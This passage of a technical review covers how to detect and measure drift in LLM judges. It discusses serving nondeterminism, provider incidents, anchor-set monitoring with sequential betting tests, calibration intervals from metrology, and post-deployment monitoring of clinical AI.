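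The company's remedy was a set of batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. When it sent one prompt 1,000 times to an open model, ordinary kernels produced 80 different replies and the new ones produced only one, according to zhu-weijie (2025) in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the new kernels reduced throughput by about 61.5% in the first version and 34% after the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, improved it. The kernels also can't remove differences that come from using another type of chip or software.

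Zhu and Zhang tested the remedy by running an open model on their own server with the software's batch-invariant mode switched on. Repeated rankings disagreed 1.28% of the time when the server handled one request at a time, and 10.75% of the time when eight other streams of requests were running, an 8.4-fold increase. These figures exclude malformed rankings. If those count as disagreements, the rate rises from 7.2% to 17.0%, or about 2.4-fold.

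If every step had been batch-invariant, the extra load should have made no difference, so presumably at least one step was not. The experiment covered one model on one server, and Zhu and Zhang had no record of the driver version. Their result shows that load can cause about as much instability as they saw on commercial services, but it doesn't show that load caused the instability there.

### Identifying the model and setting a threshold

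Testers can infer little from a model's name about how steady its answers will be, so Zhu and Zhang propose that testers state in every evaluation how precisely they could identify the model.

| Level | What the testers know | What they can claim |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Only the model's name | How the service behaved during the test |
| L1 | A dated snapshot or deployment ID fixed by the provider | The model's stored parameters were the same, but its answers may still vary |
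| L2 | Their own copy of the parameters, batch-invariant kernels, and recorded hardware and software | Repeats agree far more often on a quiet server, but testers have to verify this under realistic load |

L1 may not be enough. Anthropic warns in its documentation, which Zhu and Zhang cite, that it can change the serving equipment around a fixed model and that this can cause minor differences in behaviour.

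Their main rule is to measure the noise floor before setting a threshold. The 99% agreement threshold was bound to fail because none of the four commercial services came near it. By their estimate, a pilot of about a thousand calls, roughly 2% of what they eventually made, would have revealed this. They advise using the pilot data to simulate the test, and fixing the threshold only if a healthy judge would pass at least 90% of the time and a degraded one at most 10%. A mass laboratory does something similar when it bases its control limits on the scatter of earlier check-weight readings.

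If the noise floor is too high for the purpose, a tester can combine several calls into one reading. In a simulation based on the same-day data, two combined rankings agreed 98% of the time when each came from five calls, and 99.9% when each came from nine. The tester has to fix the number of calls in advance, because repeating a request until the answers agree would make them look more consistent than they are. Combining calls works here because the judge usually returns nearly the same order, whereas many of the first campaign's solutions had no real order.

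Serving noise is only one component of an uncertainty budget, and a tester who just repeats identical requests will also miss larger sources of variation. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found that choices such as prompt wording or model could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

### Faults behind an unchanged name

A provider's service sometimes gets worse while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. A third, in the compiler that translates code for the chips, could make the program leave out the most likely next token. This fault appeared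 only with certain batch sizes, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

The misrouting began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A tester who sent 100 requests would have had a 45% chance of reaching no affected server. With a noise floor like those Zhu and Zhang measured, any effect on one or two replies would have been lost among the 12 to 26 that differed anyway. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem worse, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. Anthropic's own tests did not detect the decline. The company says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It investigated because users kept complaining. Anthropic declared the incident over on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), on 17 September, six weeks after the first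 fault.

In spring 2026 users complained again, this time about the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the trouble to three changes in the product around the model:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster, and it reversed this on 7 April.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour.
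- On 16 April new instructions told the model to keep its replies short. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company withdrew them on 20 April.

The API, which other programs use to reach the models directly, was not affected. A tester who replayed requests through it would therefore have missed the fault. Anthropic made a similar mistake. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using different versions of Claude Code from the public one, and that the company's evaluations were too narrow to catch the 3% drop.

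OpenAI has had similar problems with its coding agent, Codex, but less is known about them. AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* quotes the head of Codex as saying in May 2026 that the team had fixed two issues that could explain about 48 hours of worse performance. According to AI Scroll, OpenAI did not publish a full report. Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026) reports that in September, after complaints about the newer Astra model, the head of Codex announced that the team had found and fixed several more defects.

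### Detecting a silent change from outside

Zhu and Zhang's comparison of same-day and different-day answers can also test for silent changes. Suppose a provider replaces a model on Tuesday. Answers from the same day should still agree with one another about as often as usual, but Monday's answers should agree less often with Wednesday's. Zhu and Zhang decided beforehand to treat a gap between same-day and different-day agreement of less than 3 percentage points as noise and one of 10 points or more as a systematic change. All their gaps were half a point or less. Their data included no known change, so we can't tell from them how reliably this method would catch one.

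Users can also study records of their own work. Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the actions an agent takes through other software. InfoQ reports that she found the agent doing less research before it edited code. The symptoms she described closely matched the faults that Anthropic later described, although the company did not confirm everything in her report. Unlike replayed API requests, such records capture the whole product in real use. But the tasks differ from week to week, so a change in the user's work could look like a change in the agent.

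Anyone with a copy of the model's parameters can run a stricter check by repeating a request on their own machine. *DiFR* explains that with the same hardware and software and deterministic kernels, a single comparison is enough, because the outputs should match exactly. Providers often use different chips and their own software, so in practice the check has to allow for harmless rounding differences. If the parameters are secret, outsiders have to rely on the model's answers, which may reveal that something has changed but not whether the provider replaced the model or altered how it runs. A tester needs items with known answers to find out whether a changed judge has become less accurate.

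## Experiments that detect a changed judge with fixed labelled items

The closest AI counterpart of a laboratory's check weight is an anchor set, a fixed collection of test items with fixed human labels that the judge scores repeatedly. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li added an anchor set to a system that monitors an AI product and tested whether the system could then distinguish a worse product from a changed judge.

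### Why product changes cannot move the anchors

The system uses two judges. A cheap one scores every reply the product gives. A strong one, which costs eight times as much per call, scores a random sample of the replies, 30% in the main experiments. The monitor uses the strong judge's scores to correct the cheap judge's errors. The anchor set has up to 200 items that people have already rated. At regular intervals, for example once for every five replies from the product, the strong judge also re-scores a random anchor.

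Suppose an airline's chatbot gets worse after an update. The strong judge's scores for new replies fall, and the main monitor raises an alarm. The anchors are old replies, so an unchanged judge should score them as before. If the judge changes instead, its scores for both the anchors and the new replies shift, which can also set off the main alarm.

The main monitor keeps a separate tally for each combination of topic and quality, because an overall average can hide a decline in one topic. In one test, a monitor that pooled the topics never detected a mild decline in a single topic at any of three sampling rates. The anchor tallies pool all topics so that fewer anchors are needed. They would therefore take longer to show a change that affected only, for example, how the judge scores replies about computer code.

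### Evidence as a series of fair bets

People and judges rate each item on several qualities, such as helpfulness, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 after conversion. When the strong judge gives an anchor the score y and the human label is h, the monitor calculates a rescaled gap:

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

If the judge agrees with the label, g is 0.5, and if it scores the item 0.2 lower than people did, g is 0.4. The baseline, q, is the average of g over the whole anchor set with the original judge. If that judge already scored items higher than people did on average, q is above 0.5, and the monitor tests only for departures from q.

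Each new gap then gives a multiplier:

e = 1 + λ(q − g)

Here λ is the stake in a bet that the judge has become harsher. The monitor sets λ using only earlier readings and caps it so that e is never negative. A second tally replaces q − g with g − q for the bet that the judge has become more lenient. The evidence in each tally starts at 1, and each reading multiplies it by the new e.

For example, suppose q is 0.5 and λ stays at 1. If a harsher judge produces a gap of 0.4 every time, each reading multiplies the evidence by 1.1, and the evidence passes 100 at the 49th reading. If the judge has not changed and the gaps alternate between 0.4 and 0.6, the multipliers alternate between 1.1 and 0.9. Each pair of readings then multiplies the evidence by 0.99, so it slowly shrinks.

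The alarm threshold is 2R/α, where R is the number of rated qualities and α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm. With five qualities and α = 0.1, the threshold is 100, or 4.61 on a natural-log scale. The formula includes a factor of 2 because each quality has two tallies, one for each direction.

The threshold works because the bets are fair as long as the judge is unchanged. The average gap then equals q, so the expected value of e is 1 whatever the stake. By Ville's inequality (1939), someone who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever holding £100. Ten tallies together therefore have at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm. This limit covers the whole run, so the team can check the evidence after every reading without exceeding it.

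An ordinary significance test has no such protection. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, and twenty independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one. Even with limits at three standard deviations, a mass laboratory's control chart would have about a 48% chance of at least one false alarm over 240 readings. The laboratory can tolerate this because a second weighing usually shows within minutes whether an alarm was false.

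### Which alarm comes first

The monitor now has two alarms, one for the product and one for the anchors, and needs a rule for combining them. The rule depends on a guard window, W, the number of further items the team waits for after the product alarm.

| What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Neither alarm sounds | None |
| The anchor alarm sounds before the product alarm, or within W items after it | Judge |
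| The product alarm sounds and W items pass without an anchor alarm | System |
| Only the anchor alarm sounds | Judge |

If both the product and the judge have changed, the intended verdict is "judge", because a product alarm based on a changed judge is unreliable. The team has to deal with the judge first and then recheck the product. Widening the window delays a "system" verdict, but it cannot raise the risk of wrongly blaming an unchanged judge above α, because Ville's inequality bounds that risk for a run of any length.

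### Detecting a more lenient judge

Yitao Li tested the design on 1,498 assistant replies from the HelpSteer2 dataset and 1,498 summaries from the TL;DR dataset. People had rated the replies on five qualities and the summaries on four. Each condition had 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items, and any change started at item 300.

In one experiment, the strong judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. Average scores rose by up to 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale.

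| Anchors | Judge re-scores an anchor | Detected, HelpSteer2 | Detected, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Once every 20 items | 4 of 60 (7%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| 150 | Once every 8 items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | Once every 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

The number of anchors and the frequency rose together here, so we can't tell from the table which mattered more. Frequency probably did, because each re-scoring adds only one reading, however large the set is. With 900 items left after the change, re-scoring once every 20 items gives 45 readings, and once every five gives 180. On HelpSteer2 the most frequent schedule typically took 498 items, or about 100 readings, to detect the change, so 45 readings were unlikely to be enough. A further test, with a stricter judge, kept the set at 200 anchors and varied only the frequency. Re-scoring once every five items instead of once every 20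 cut the typical delay from 830 items to 430. A larger set is still useful, because it is more likely to represent the product's ordinary work.

The same streams were also used to compare the betting method with two older ones. A rolling z-test repeatedly checks whether the average of the most recent gaps differs from the baseline, here at the 5% level. *Who Drifted* describes this as the industry default but gives no evidence of how many teams use it. The Page–Hinkley test adds up departures from the baseline and raises an alarm when the total rises far enough above its lowest point, with the threshold set using 60 separate streams in which nothing changed. The test is closely related to the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which quality engineers use to catch small lasting shifts. In the table, the first figure is for HelpSteer2 and the second for TL;DR.

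| Method | False alarms, no change | Detected the lenient judge | Detected a stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |

The z-test's detection rates match the share of streams in which it had raised no alarm before the change. It therefore raised an alarm in every stream eventually, so these rates are not evidence of skill. Page–Hinkley kept false alarms low but missed most of the lenient changes, although different settings might have helped it. The comparison also suggests that the 60 of 60 in the earlier table is slightly too high. For the same anchor readings, the comparison excludes alarms raised before the change and gives 97%, or 58 of 60, so two of the 60 detections were probably false alarms counted as detections.

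### Too few anchors put the blame on the product

The monitor did not attribute the change to the product in any of the streams with the lenient judge. But the main monitor detects only falling scores, and a lenient judge raises them, so the test was almost certain to give this result.

A harder test used the same strong judge with a stricter prompt that told it to give full marks only to flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Average scores fell by as much as 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR, enough to set off the product alarm. With 200 anchors, one re-scoring every five items and a guard window of 300 items, the monitor correctly attributed the alarm to the judge in 110 of 120 HelpSteer2 streams. In half of those, the product had also declined. The monitor attributed the alarm to the product in the other ten, and in 29 when the window was 50 items. On TL;DR, where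 the larger shift set off the anchor alarm sooner, it was right in all 120 streams with the 300-item window. (The paper's text gives 240 of 240, but its table lists 120 streams.)

With fewer anchors, the method can wrongly attribute a change in the judge to the product. Another test artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 while the product stayed the same. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring every 20 items, the monitor attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 58 of 60 TL;DR streams. With 200 anchors and one re-scoring every five items, it made this error in no HelpSteer2 streams and five TL;DR streams. In the sparser setup, the main monitor received strong-judge scores for 30% of all replies, six times as many readings as the anchors supplied. It typically reached its threshold about 300 items before the anchor alarm sounded, so the alarm came after the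 50-item guard window had closed.

Sampling more new replies without increasing anchor re-scoring makes this mistake more likely. Under the stricter prompt, with anchors every five items and a window of 50, the share of changed judges mistaken for a change in the product rose from 3% to 33% as the main monitor's sampling rate rose from its lowest setting to 30%. A team that samples more new replies therefore has to increase anchor re-scoring too, or wait longer before blaming the product.

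Much of this race comes from scoring the anchors one at a time. A team could instead re-score the whole set as soon as the product alarm sounds, like the laboratory's second weighing. Yitao Li did not test this, but at the prices in *Who Drifted*, 200 calls to the strong judge cost about 31 cents. Long records of an AI agent's work would cost more to score than short replies, but probably still less than withdrawing a healthy product.

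Detecting a worse product was harder than detecting a changed judge. When only the product declined, the best-tested configuration detected the decline in 41 of 60 HelpSteer2 streams and 56 of 60 TL;DR streams, and it wrongly reported a changed judge in two streams on each dataset. Most misses ended with the verdict "none". The full setup cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every reply.

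### What the simulated streams leave out

The judges scored each item once, and the simulation replayed those stored scores in different random draws. The result of 60 out of 60 therefore comes from testing one change of judge 60 times, and it gives little evidence of how often the method would catch other changes. The switch was from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller model with a different name, although the paper calls it a "silent version bump". A provider that alters a model without changing its name may cause a much smaller shift. As a rule of thumb, a shift half as large takes about four times as many readings to detect.

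Using stored scores in the simulation also removes serving noise, the variation between identical requests that Zhu and Zhang measured. Random noise is harmless if it doesn't shift the judge's average, but the 10% limit on false alarms holds only if the baseline exactly equals the unchanged judge's average. It does in the simulation, because an unchanged judge always returns its stored score. In live use, a single pass through the anchors gives only an estimate of that average. Any error in the estimate looks like a small permanent change in the judge, and a monitor that runs for long enough will raise a false alarm because of it.

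Other work on this kind of test has the same difficulty. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 2.5% in simulation, within its 5% limit, but notes that the limit assumes the parameters are known and that a fully valid version would have to allow for uncertainty in them. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that estimating the betting formula from calibration data weakens the exact guarantee.

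The judge's average may also move from day to day, for example with the load on the provider's servers. The anchor alarm would then correctly detect a change in the readings, even though nobody had updated the judge. A sensible precaution is to score the whole anchor set on several days before monitoring begins, as a mass laboratory does with a new check weight.

*Who Drifted* also assumes that the human labels stay valid, but detecting a change depends little on this assumption. The label h appears in both the new gap and the baseline, so over the whole set it cancels out, and the average gap moves by half the average change in the judge's scores. An unchanged judge would give the same gaps even if every label had become outdated. Labels do make the readings less noisy if people and the judge broadly agree about which items are better. The team also needs them to tell whether a changed judge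 has become less accurate.

### Smaller sets and changes that an average hides

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges mark 977 Portuguese practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and compared five pairs of older and newer models. In all five pairs, the newer model differed in severity from the older one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked them 125 points higher than Nova Lite.

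Re-scoring 20 essays detected four of the five differences at least 86% of the time. The smallest difference, 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus, took about 100 essays to detect. Most of these differences were larger, relative to the scale, than the lenient shift in *Who Drifted*. Sunkavalli compared each essay's new score with its own old score, so variation between essays cancelled out. Yitao Li's monitor compares each anchor with the average for the whole set, which leaves that variation in as noise. Comparing each anchor with its own earlier scores would probably let the monitor work with fewer readings.

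Sunkavalli's test is designed for a single comparison between two known versions. Its false-alarm rate was about 5%, so a team that ran it weekly for a year would have roughly a 93% chance of at least one false alarm, if the weeks were independent. The study also had every judge re-mark 12 fixed essays at three points during data collection to catch unannounced changes. The only problem this revealed was that the provider had withdrawn access to Claude Sonnet 4, which any request would have shown. Neither experiment has caught a provider secretly changing a judge.

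Both methods track the judge's average score, which can hide large changes. Zhang and Yang had older and newer versions of three open models score 48 anchor research proposals and a larger pool of ordinary ones. The new version of Gemma was stricter on the anchors by 0.30 standard deviations, but on the pool by only 0.11, a difference too small to be sure of. Within the pool, it was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third, and these changes largely cancelled out in the average.

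Mistral's new version was more lenient on average, but the main problem was that it gave 93% of the pool the same score. It still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal and could list the proposal's defects, so the fault lay in the final step, converting the assessment into a number. The same version still told good work from bad on 48 pieces of code review. Anchors from a different kind of work would therefore have missed the fault, for much the same reason that microscopes calibrated on line spacing gave wrong line widths.

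Zhang and Yang therefore recommend checking the spread and order of the scores before the average. They estimate that about 200 calls on the anchors can show which kind of change has occurred, and that the set needs at least 24 or so anchors, including both good and flawed work. They set the thresholds for this check after seeing some of the data, then tried it on two pairs of commercial models. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, scores shifted towards strictness by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. So the anchors overstated the shift for Gemma and understated it for GPT. They are better for detecting that a judge has changed than for estimating how much its scores of everyday work will move.

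A change of judge isn't necessarily an improvement either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges of increasing size from one family and successive releases from another, and found a robust gain at only one step, between the two smallest models.

### A stable judge can still misjudge a new product

Anchors show whether a judge still scores old outputs as it used to, but not whether it scores a new product's outputs correctly. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) measured how much this limitation matters, using 35 AI coding agents that had each tried to fix 250 real software bugs. The software's own tests showed which fixes worked. Three LLM judges then assessed the fixes without seeing the test results.

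The judges stayed the same, but their error rates depended heavily on which agent's work they judged. GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of failed repairs, depending on the agent. All three judges accepted failed repairs more often when they came from stronger agents, even among failed repairs of the same fault. An anchor set made from an older agent's work would have given steady readings while the judge became less reliable on a new agent's work.

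The effect on decisions was milder. Across 20 upgrades and three judges, 32 of 60 comparisons contained a detectable error that depended on the version. In 11 of the 60, the judge's verdict on the upgrade differed from the test outcome, usually because the judge reported an improvement that the test results were too uncertain to confirm. No judge confidently preferred a version that did significantly worse on the tests.

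That did happen with customer-service agents. On simulated shop enquiries, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 71% of the time and one based on GPT-4o 62%, according to the final state of the shop's database. But GPT-6 Sol, acting as judge, rated the GPT-4o agent almost 18 points higher than the Claude agent. One apparent reason is that the shop's policy told agents not to use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. The Claude agent broke this rule in every conversation, and the judge cited the rule in about a third of the agent's successes that it rejected. The database check did not cover the rule. Whether GPT-6 Sol was wrong depends on whether following the rule is part of the measurand. If a shop had replaced the GPT-4o agent with the Claude one, the anchors would have stayed steady, the score would have fallen, and the guard-window rule would have attributed the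 fall to the product.

Correcting the judge's scores with error rates measured on the old version's work often increases the error. Suppose a judge accepts 75% of good repairs and 50% of bad ones. Its acceptance rate rises by 0.25 points for each extra point of true success, so the standard correction divides by 0.25. If the new version's style makes the judge accept 5 points more of its work, good and bad alike, the correction turns that 5-point error into a 20-point error. In Jiapeng Li's data, the correction raised the average error in comparing versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of 60 comparisons worse.

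The alternative is to label some of the new outputs. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) learn how a cheap judge's scores translate into those of a trusted reference. For each new version of a product, or each new period, they recommend collecting 50 to 200 fresh reference labels and testing whether the translated scores are still right on average. The reference in their experiment was another model, GPT-5, rather than people. The translated scores passed the test for three new versions and failed it for a deliberately unhelpful one, overestimating its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

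Fixed anchors are optional in that method. One check compares the judge's old and current rankings of the anchors. It would miss a judge that lowered every score by the same amount, because the ranking would not change. The method therefore also tracks the remaining errors with CUSUM or EWMA charts.

A team needs both fresh labels and fixed anchors to find the cause of a problem. If the judge disagrees with fresh labels but its scores on the anchors hold steady, it is probably misreading something about the new outputs. If its anchor scores have moved too, the judge has changed. Fresh labels cost more because the team has to pay for them again with every release, and using a judge does little to reduce the number needed. With 80 labelled tasks, Jiapeng Li's interval for the difference between two coding agents was 14.9 points wide using the test results alone and 14.2 points wide with the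 judge's verdicts added.

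## Checking monitors in service and deciding how often to recalibrate

A team with an anchor set and money for fresh human labels still has to decide how often to use them. Laboratories make the same decision for every balance and thermometer they own when they set its calibration interval, the time or amount of use allowed between calibrations. An instrument can give wrong results for months before anyone notices if the interval is too long, but the laboratory pays for calibrations that find nothing wrong if it is too short.

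### How laboratories choose an interval

ILAC, an association of accreditation bodies, and OIML, the international organisation for legal metrology, jointly published *Guidelines for the determination of recalibration intervals of measuring equipment* (2022). The guidelines recommend no single method, but they advise laboratories to start with a risk assessment, calibrate new equipment more often, and revise the interval as results come in. The previous edition, *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007), advised against relying on "engineering intuition" or on fixed intervals that nobody reviews.

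The simplest method is the staircase. In the 2007 edition's example, a laboratory lengthens the interval between calibrations if the error is within 80% of the allowed limit and shortens it if the error exceeds the limit. Suppose an airline allows its judge's average score to differ from human labels by up to 5 points, so that 80% of the limit is 4 points. A judge that is 3 points off might go from monthly checks to one every six weeks, and a judge that is 6 points off might go to one every two weeks. Both editions warn against lengthening an interval too far this way, because a failed calibration may force a laboratory to withdraw or redo a large number of results.

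The 2022 edition rates this method and several others for reliability and effort. The last column below shows how each method would suit an AI judge that a provider hosts and can replace.

| Method | Rule | Reliability | Effort | Problem with a hosted judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | Lengthen after a good result, shorten after a bad one | Medium | Low | A quiet spell lengthens the interval just before the next update |
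| Control chart | Calculate the interval from past drift and scatter | High | High | Between updates there may be no gradual drift to project |
| Time in use | Calibrate after a set number of hours of use | Medium | Medium | The judge can change while nobody is using it |
| In-service check | Run a quick check daily, and calibrate fully if it fails | High | Low | The quick check may miss the fault |

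Yitao Li's monitor re-scored one anchor for every five replies, in effect using the time-in-use method. Counting items instead of days limits how many results a team has to redo after a failure, even though running a model doesn't wear it out.

The in-service check is the closest match to an anchor set. Laboratories do this check with portable equipment or a purpose-built "black box" that tests a few critical properties. ILAC and OIML caution that the instrument may be failing in a way the box does not test. The box can also change, so it needs its own recalibration interval. For an anchor set, that means having people review the labels periodically.

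### From a failure rate to an interval

NIST's *Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals for Laboratory Standards* (2019) sets targets for reliability, the probability that an instrument is still within its permitted limits when its next calibration is due. The target is 99% if a component contributes more than 25% of a measurement's uncertainty and 95% if it contributes between 1% and 25%.

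Suppose a team checks a monitor every week, corrects it whenever it is out of tolerance, and finds that this happens in one check out of ten. If failures come at a constant rate λ, the probability that the monitor is still within tolerance after t days is

R(t) = e^(−λt)

Since R(7) is 0.90, the interval for 95% reliability is

t = 7 × ln(0.95) / ln(0.90) ≈ 3.4 days

For 99% reliability, the team would need a check about every 16 hours.

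These figures depend on the "one in ten" failure rate, which is uncertain. Two failures in 20 weeks would give that average, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. For 95% reliability, the interval would be four weeks at the lowest rate and less than a day at the highest. The check can also give false alarms, as Sunkavalli's test for a changed judge does about 5% of the time. If the weekly check did the same, about half of its failures would be false alarms, and weekly checks would almost meet the 95% target already.

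Laboratories starting without data can use NIST's suggested intervals, such as 12 months for a balance and 48 months for a one-kilogram reference weight. For cast-iron weights, NIST suggests six months until the laboratory has evidence that they are stable. NIST does not accept "as needed" alone as an interval, or a lack of funding as a reason to extend one.

### Why updates need their own checks

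The formula assumes that a monitor is equally likely to fail on any day. But an AI judge may stay the same for weeks and then change in one step, when the provider releases a new version or somebody edits the prompt.

Suppose the provider updates a monitor every ten weeks, and each update puts it out of tolerance. Weekly checks would again find one failure in ten, so the formula would give an interval of 3.4 days. The team would run about 20 checks between updates, nearly all on a monitor that had not changed since the previous check. After an update, the faulty monitor would still run for an average of 1.7 days before the next check. A single check before the new version goes live would find the fault without that delay.

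Medical papers list events that should trigger a check. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* calls for reassessment when someone retrains a model, changes a threshold or alters how data reach the model. *Integrating natural language processing into radiation oncology* adds downtime and new computing hardware to these triggers, and recommends using the same stable reference dataset for every check. The equipment that supplies the data matters too. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* reports that updates to breast X-ray machines can change the images that AI software reads, and that hospitals sometimes can't reverse them.

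It is less clear which changes are small enough to ignore. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes full retesting after changes to a model's architecture, but treats it as unnecessary after code fixes. Skipping it then looks risky, since Anthropic's problems with Claude Code in spring 2026 all came from changes around the model, while the model itself stayed the same.

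Regular checks are still necessary because users don't hear about every change. Nobody outside Anthropic could have scheduled a check for the day in August 2025 when its servers began misrouting requests. A sensible schedule therefore has a full check at every known change and regular checks in between to catch the rest.

### Netflix's weekly check by human raters

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that Netflix checked every week. Each week, an LLM wrote hundreds of thousands of short explanations of why a viewer might like a film or series. Three versions of the judge, one for each essential criterion, checked every explanation. If the judge rejected an explanation, the LLM could revise it up to three times before the system dropped it.

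Each week, at least three raters labelled each of about 300 sampled explanations, and the majority label became the reference. The sample included some explanations that the judge had accepted at once, some that it had accepted after revision and some that it had rejected for good. It was weighted towards newly added titles, where problems were most likely.

Netflix had no fixed pass mark. It scored the judge and each individual rater against the majority label, and required

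judge's score ≥ raters' mean score − 2s

where s is the standard deviation of the raters' scores. If three raters agree with the majority 95%, 92% and 89% of the time, their mean is 92%, s is 3 points and the judge needs 86%. In a week with harder examples, the raters might score 90%, 82% and 74%. The judge would then need only 66%.

This avoids penalising the judge for cases that people also find difficult. But poorly trained raters would lower the standard in the same way, even if the cases were no harder. The raters also help decide the majority label, which makes them look slightly better than the judge and so raises the standard a little. With only three raters, s is also a very rough estimate.

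A score below the bar is supposed to trigger retuning, in which a program rewrites the judge's instructions to fit the enlarged set of labels and a person reviews the new version before it goes live. The judge never fell below the bar during a five-week trial with tens of millions of viewers, so Netflix has tested retuning only offline. Kong and colleagues say they do not know how the system would behave over years.

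The weekly sample is a renewed reference, so it covers new titles and the judge can't have been tuned on it. If agreement fell, the team would still need a frozen anchor set to tell whether the judge had changed.

Kong and colleagues suggest another diagnostic. If fewer explanations pass at the first attempt for a sustained period, they say, the LLM writing them has got worse and the judge has not drifted. But a stricter judge would cause the same fall, so the human labels would be needed to check whether the extra rejections were deserved.

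The people reading the samples also found faults that the scores did not show. Some comparisons between stand-up comedy specials relied on shared tags even though the shows had very different cultural settings. Other explanations met every essential criterion but were still confusing. When such faults recur, Netflix's experts revise the labelling guidelines, which govern both the raters and the judge's instructions. Agreement between the judge and the raters could therefore stay at 92% even though both now apply a different standard.

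### Clinical AI in service

Hospitals have used AI long enough to have records of monitoring it, though many still do little monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a post-deployment surveillance plan. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, most of them without continuous drift detection.

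The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, runs 17 of its own radiology programs more than 10,000 times a week in total. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the clinic's daily alerts, weekly control charts and yearly reviews. Twice, a program's weekly count of runs fell to zero. In one case, staff had changed the description attached to a type of brain scan, so the software no longer sent those scans to the program. In the other, a change in the hospital's technical systems had cut off a program that outlines the prostate.

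An AI program that outlines arteries in the head and neck often crashed, and each crash seemed to have a different cause when staff looked at complaints individually. When they pooled a year's cases for the yearly review, they found that a new type of scanner was producing images too large for the program. Specialists took a median of 44 minutes to prepare a case without the program's outline, compared with 19 minutes with it.

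None of these discoveries required reference labels, so such checks are easy enough to run all the time. But counting runs can't detect an outline in the wrong place. Mayo depends on people to report these errors, and for three programs it can also compare the AI's outlines with specialists' corrected versions.

Checking the input data also takes little effort and has a similar limit. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model at the health provider Clalit that predicts which patients will need hospital care. Monitoring the model's inputs revealed a shift in the values of one laboratory test, LDH. The model had not changed, but its inputs no longer meant quite the same thing as when Clalit trained it. Researchers then reran old predictions with and without a correction to estimate the effect. The paper suggests that the shift could have affected the final risk score if the model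 had relied more heavily on that test.

The closest clinical counterpart to a frozen anchor set comes from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. In *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model*, Barati, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested software that outlines organs on scans so that doctors can plan radiotherapy around them. The hospital had approved one version in 2022 using 18 patients' scans for each of several body regions. When the vendor's upgrade arrived in 2025, the team ran the new version on the same scans and compared both versions' outlines with ones doctors had approved.

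Most results were stable, but in one patient the new version drew the spinal canal along the chest wall. An average over 18 patients can hide such a failure, so Barati and colleagues recommend checking individual cases. Even then, a fault that affects one patient in 20 has a 40% chance of appearing in none of the 18.

Scores for the spinal cord also fell, but Barati and colleagues caution against reading this as a true decline. The hospital's reference outlines labelled "spinal cord" trace the wider spinal canal, so anyone comparing scores under that label needs to know which structure it refers to. Outlines of the jawbone improved on all three measures, although the jawbone model was not among the eight that the vendor had updated. An unchanged model should draw the same outline on the same scan, so something else in the upgrade had probably changed. It is therefore safer to run the whole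 check set after an update than only the parts the vendor lists as new.

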